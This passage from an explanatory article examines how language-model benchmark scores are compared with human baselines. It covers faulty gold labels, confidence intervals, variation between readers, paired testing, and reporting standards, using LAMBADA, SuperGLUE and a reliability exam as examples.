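Most participants disagreed with the gold label on the first three words. They split almost evenly on "line", so neither label would be fair to all careful readers. On "fall" and "picture" they clearly preferred the other label. If the benchmark is meant to measure ordinary readers' understanding, those two labels should be changed. Averaged over the six items, a participant matched the gold label about 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers were looking for debatable items, so the labels in the rest of the benchmark are probably much more reliable.

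Even a small share of wrong labels has a noticeable effect on scores. Suppose a yes-or-no test has wrong labels on a share *e* of its items, and a person judges a share *a* of all items correctly. The person's measured score is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 5% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect reader scores 95%, and someone who judges 95% of the items correctly scores 90.5%. A model that scores 97% on the same test must have matched at least 40% of the wrong labels.

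To estimate the label error rate *e*, researchers can ask qualified people to answer a random sample of items without seeing the gold labels, and then examine the disagreements. If they find 10 wrong labels among 200, the error rate is probably between about 3% and 9%, so the ceiling is probably between about 91% and 97%. That range is often too wide to tell whether a model at 94% can still improve.

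### Finding faulty items

Checking only the items that models get wrong takes less work than checking them all. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve language models on medical questions and found 107 that all twelve had missed. It reproduces three of them. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the gold label is to check the pulse. In the third, a typo has garbled the gold answer, so there is no well-formed correct option.

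On all three questions, the models agreed on an answer that differed from the gold label. Wrong answers to a sound but very hard question would probably be more scattered. Still, agreement among models doesn't prove that the label is wrong, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. No clinicians checked the questions for the study, which describes them only as warranting review.

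This kind of search also misses wrong labels that the models have learned to reproduce, because it can only find labels that differ from the models' answers. Declerck and colleagues point to another method, which Rodriguez and colleagues used on SQuAD in 2021. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for questions with certain warning signs, such as strong systems tending to miss them more often than weak ones, and found far more labelling errors in those questions than in the others.

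Items that people miss aren't necessarily faulty. *The Shared Word* (2026) gave people and language models the same Dutch word puzzles and collected three human judgments on each. All three were wrong on 43 puzzles, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those. The researchers inspected them by hand, found no single cause, and concluded that the model seemed better at generating and evaluating candidate answers. Treating the puzzles people missed as unsolvable would have set the ceiling too low and hidden a real advantage of the model.

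Nobody knows the ceiling for LAMBADA, where even a careful reader may prefer a synonym of the expected word. PaLM's score suggests that the ceiling is at least about 90%, unless the model had memorised some of the passages.

### Exceeding people by learning the errors

A model trained on a benchmark's data can learn recurring mistakes in the labels and gain points by repeating them, which people who haven't seen the data can't do.

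Nangia and Bowman's results for the GLUE items on which all five workers agreed provide some evidence of this. Any competent system should do better on those items than on the full set, but Declerck and colleagues note that systems did worse on some tasks. They take this as a sign that the systems had learned quirks common to the training and test sets.

The inference is reasonable, but some of the drops may have another cause. Removing items can change the balance of labels, and CoLA's Matthews correlation depends on that balance. A stronger test would be to correct the labels on a few hundred items and rescore the models and the humans. If a model was ahead because it had learned the errors, its lead would shrink.

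A model could also outscore careful readers on LAMBADA if it was trained on the novels. It could then supply "coffee" where a person would reasonably guess "tea", because it had memorized the text rather than because it understood the passage better.

### How precise is 86 out of 100?

Chu's reader would probably have scored slightly differently on another 100 passages. The Wilson interval gives a range of true scores that are compatible with the result. If *p* is the observed share of correct answers and *n* the number of items, its two ends are

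(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.86 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 78% to 91%. GPT-3's 86.4% and PaLM's 89.7% both fall inside it.

The Wilson interval is safer than the familiar "plus or minus" formula when scores are close to 100%. On SuperGLUE's COPA task, people got all 100 items right. The simpler formula would give a margin of zero, even though 100 correct answers don't prove that people never make a mistake. The Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%.

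The same calculation casts doubt on several of SuperGLUE's rankings. The table shows the human and best-system scores from Declerck and colleagues, and adds an interval for the items that people answered.

| Task | Items people answered | Human score | 95% interval | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 89.0% | 81–94% | 92.4% |
| COPA | 100 | 100.0% | 96–100% | 99.4% |
| Word-in-Context | 300 | 80.0% | 75–84% | 77.7% |
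| RTE | 500 | 93.6% | 91–95% | 96.0% |

The system's score falls outside the human interval only on RTE. The samples are too small to show that the system was better on BoolQ, or that people were better on the other two tasks.

The models' scores on LAMBADA are much more precise. With 5,153 test passages, the margin is about 0.9 points for GPT-3 and 0.8 for PaLM. But those margins account only for which passages were chosen, and changing the prompt moved GPT-3's score by ten points or more. Anyone who reports a margin under one point for a model should also report which prompts they tried.

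A team planning a new baseline can work out in advance how many passages it needs. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *d*, using the usual 95% standard and treating the model's score as exact. The number of passages is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The reader and PaLM differ by 3.7 points, and detecting a gap of that size requires about 690 passages. If the reader and PaLM answered separate samples of equal size, each sample would need about 1,200.

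### Variation between people

Even 690 passages would describe only one reader very well. Someone who wants to know how readers in general perform has to allow for the chance that this one was unusually good or bad. When several people all answer the same items, the variance of their average score is

(person variance ÷ people) + (item variance ÷ items) + (interaction variance ÷ (people × items))

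Person variance measures how much people differ in overall ability, and item variance measures how much passages differ in difficulty. The interaction covers random slips and anything specific to one person reading one passage, such as a sailor recognising a nautical word that better readers miss.

The person variance can't be estimated from a single reader, because there is nobody to compare the reader with, but an assumed value shows how much it could matter. If readers' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the person variance is 25. Sampling 100 passages adds 0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 100, or about 12 in squared percentage points. The total variance is 37, so the standard error is 6.1 points and the 95% margin is about 12 points either way. The plausible range for readers in general is therefore 74% to 98%.

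Five points may be too low an estimate of the standard deviation between readers. On OmniVCBench, the scores of the three biologists who took the test had a standard deviation of about 10 points. On SloPragEval, a 2025 test of implied meaning in Slovene, people averaged about 85%, and the standard deviation reached 16 points on one category of question. If the standard deviation between LAMBADA readers were 10 points, the margin around the one reader's 86% would be 21 points. The range would then extend past 100%, and the score would be nearly useless as an estimate for readers in general.

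A fixed budget is usually best spent on testing more people. The table assumes a standard deviation of 5 points between readers and splits the remaining variance equally between items and the interaction between readers and items.

| Design | Total answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reader, 100 passages | 100 | ±12 points |
| 1 reader, 700 passages | 700 | ±10 points |
| 20 readers, 35 different passages each | 700 | ±3.4 points |
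| 20 readers, the same 100 passages | 2,000 | ±5.4 points |
| 20 readers, the same 700 passages | 14,000 | ±2.9 points |

Seven hundred answers from one person give a margin of error three times as wide as 700 from twenty people. Giving everyone the same 100 passages costs more and produces a worse estimate, because the result depends on whether those passages happened to be easy. But it does show directly how much readers differ.

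Human baselines from small samples are still common. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 multiple-choice questions, many with a trick in the wording, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants. Its website included the claim, since struck out, that people outperformed every model tested, including the best, Claude Fable, at 81.9%. That claim was always weak. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of nine participants has a margin of error of about 8 points, more than four times the 1.8-point gap. It would be just as hard to show that a model scoring 86% is better than people.

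### Giving both the same items

Testing people and the model on the same items removes some of this uncertainty. If the sample happens to be easy, both scores rise, and the gap between them changes less than either score does.

In Chu and colleagues' study, for example, the best model scored 49.0% on the LAMBADA test set, 37 points below the human reader's 86%. On the 100 passages the reader answered, the model scored 55%, which narrows the gap to 31 points. Those passages were apparently easier than average for the model, so subtracting 49 from 86 would give the reader some credit for an easier sample.

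To see how much precision this can add, suppose a person and a model answer the same 400 passages. The person misses 56 and the model misses 41, a gap of 3.75 points. If 30 of the misses are on the same passages, only the person is wrong on 26, and only the model is wrong on 11. The passages on which both are right or both are wrong contribute nothing to the gap, so its standard error depends almost entirely on the other 37:

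√(26 + 11 − (26 − 11)²/400) / 400 ≈ 1.5 points

The 95% margin is about 3.0 points, which is smaller than the gap. If each had answered a separate set of 400 passages, the margin would have been 4.5 points, and the same gap could have been due to chance.

Testing people and models on the same items makes the comparison more precise if both find the same ones hard. *The Shared Word* found that they generally do. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong and 46.8% of those on which all three were right. The pattern was less regular for smaller models. If a model's mistakes are unrelated to people's, using the same items adds little precision, though it still ensures that neither side gets an easier test.

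Testing a model and people on the same items doesn't reduce the uncertainty about human performance. Even if PaLM and one reader both answered all 5,153 test passages, the result would still compare PaLM with only one reader.

### The narrowest claim for LAMBADA

GPT-2 scored 63.24%, far below the 78% at the bottom of the interval for Chu's reader, so it did worse than that reader. Allowing for a 5-point spread between readers lowers the bottom of the interval to 74%, which is still above GPT-2's score, so GPT-2 was probably worse than most people who concentrate as well as that reader did.

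The narrowest claim about GPT-3 is that, after several solved examples, it guessed the last word correctly about as often as one native speaker had on a different set of 100 passages. "GPT-3 matched human performance" is too strong, because a score inside the confidence interval isn't evidence that the two are equal. Anyone claiming equality should decide beforehand how large a difference would be unimportant. If that difference is three percentage points, the native speaker would need to be tested on about 510 passages to make the interval narrow enough, even if the two scores were identical.

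PaLM scored 3.7 points above the reader, but with only 100 passages the difference could be due to chance. The same data don't show that PaLM was still below human level either. OpenAI's "95%+" would have shown that if it had come from a test, but it has no known source. The estimate of 71% for a third crowdworker would put PaLM above human level, but it depends on an assumption about how passages vary in difficulty.

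### Being right every time

All these comparisons measure how often a single attempt is right. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, tests whether a model is right every time. Its 544 prompts are simple tasks, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families of four, each made up of a seed prompt and three close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers.

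Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, which requires 16 correct answers per family of prompts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of prompts on one try and 92.4% of families. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have completed only about 70% of families (0.978 to the power 16), so they must cluster in a small number of families. The top five models could also solve every family at least once, so their failures were intermittent even in the families where they made mistakes.

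*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, though readers might assume from the exam's title that people would score close to 100%. Four independent raters answered each seed, and every seed in the final set had at least three correct answers. If the average covers only the final set, exactly one rater was wrong on each of about 50 of its 136 seeds.

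On a single attempt, the best models scored several points higher than the raters. The comparison isn't exact, because the reported ratings cover only the seeds, while the models also answered the variants. Kelly and colleagues also dropped seeds that two or more raters missed, which raises the human average, so new raters would probably score somewhat below 90.8%. They kept a seed only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, which makes the exam harder for models than a random set of simple questions would be.

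The models' 85.8% counts a family only if all 16 answers are correct, while the raters' 90.8% requires just one correct answer, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that people are more reliable. If a rater's errors were random, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get all 16 answers right in only about 21% of families. If the same rater always missed the same families and made no errors on the others, the figure would be 90.8%. The true human figure probably lies between the two, but it can't be determined from the raters' single attempts.

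Measuring human reliability would take some care, because a person who answers the same prompt four times in a row will remember the earlier answers. Researchers could spread the attempts over several weeks and mix the variants with other tasks. Until someone does this, the exam is good evidence that models are less reliable than their one-try scores suggest, but it doesn't show whether people are more reliable than models.

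The exam does handle sampling error well. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the exam's confidence intervals come from resampling its 136 families of four related prompts. A program draws 136 families at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Drawing whole families matters because a model that fails one variant will often fail the others, so four related prompts carry less information than four unrelated ones. Treating all 544 prompts as independent would make the margins too narrow, by up to half.

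Those intervals are for the whole exam, which includes 316 prompts with images. A claim about language should rely on the 228 text-only prompts. These come from only 57 families, so a model that scored similarly on them would have a margin about one and a half times as wide as on the full exam.

### What to report

Readers can follow the five steps only if researchers publish the necessary details. STREAM (ChemBio) requires details of how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Declerck and colleagues would also have researchers report the annotators' cultural background and hourly pay, the training and guidelines they received, how many people answered each item, how the researchers combined the answers, and the individual answers.

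They also suggest balancing easy and hard items and reporting accuracy at each level of difficulty, because a single average depends on the mix. Another suggestion is to replace test items from time to time, which makes memorised answers less useful. But each replacement needs a new human baseline, because people's scores on the old items are a poor standard for judging a model on the new ones.

Declerck and colleagues also recommend asking annotators to explain their answers. Writing explanations should make annotators more careful and help researchers find ambiguous items. It would probably also raise the human score, so a fair comparison would have to let the model reason before it answers.

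Their list does not include a margin of error, a serious omission when the human score is based on 100 items. Researchers should report one for the human score and one for the model's score, and say whether the human margin includes differences between people. They should also give the estimated share of faulty labels, or state that nobody has checked them. For the 86% human score on LAMBADA, a short note under the chart would be enough: one native speaker, 100 development passages, a 95% interval of 78–91% that leaves out variation between readers, and no check of the gold labels.
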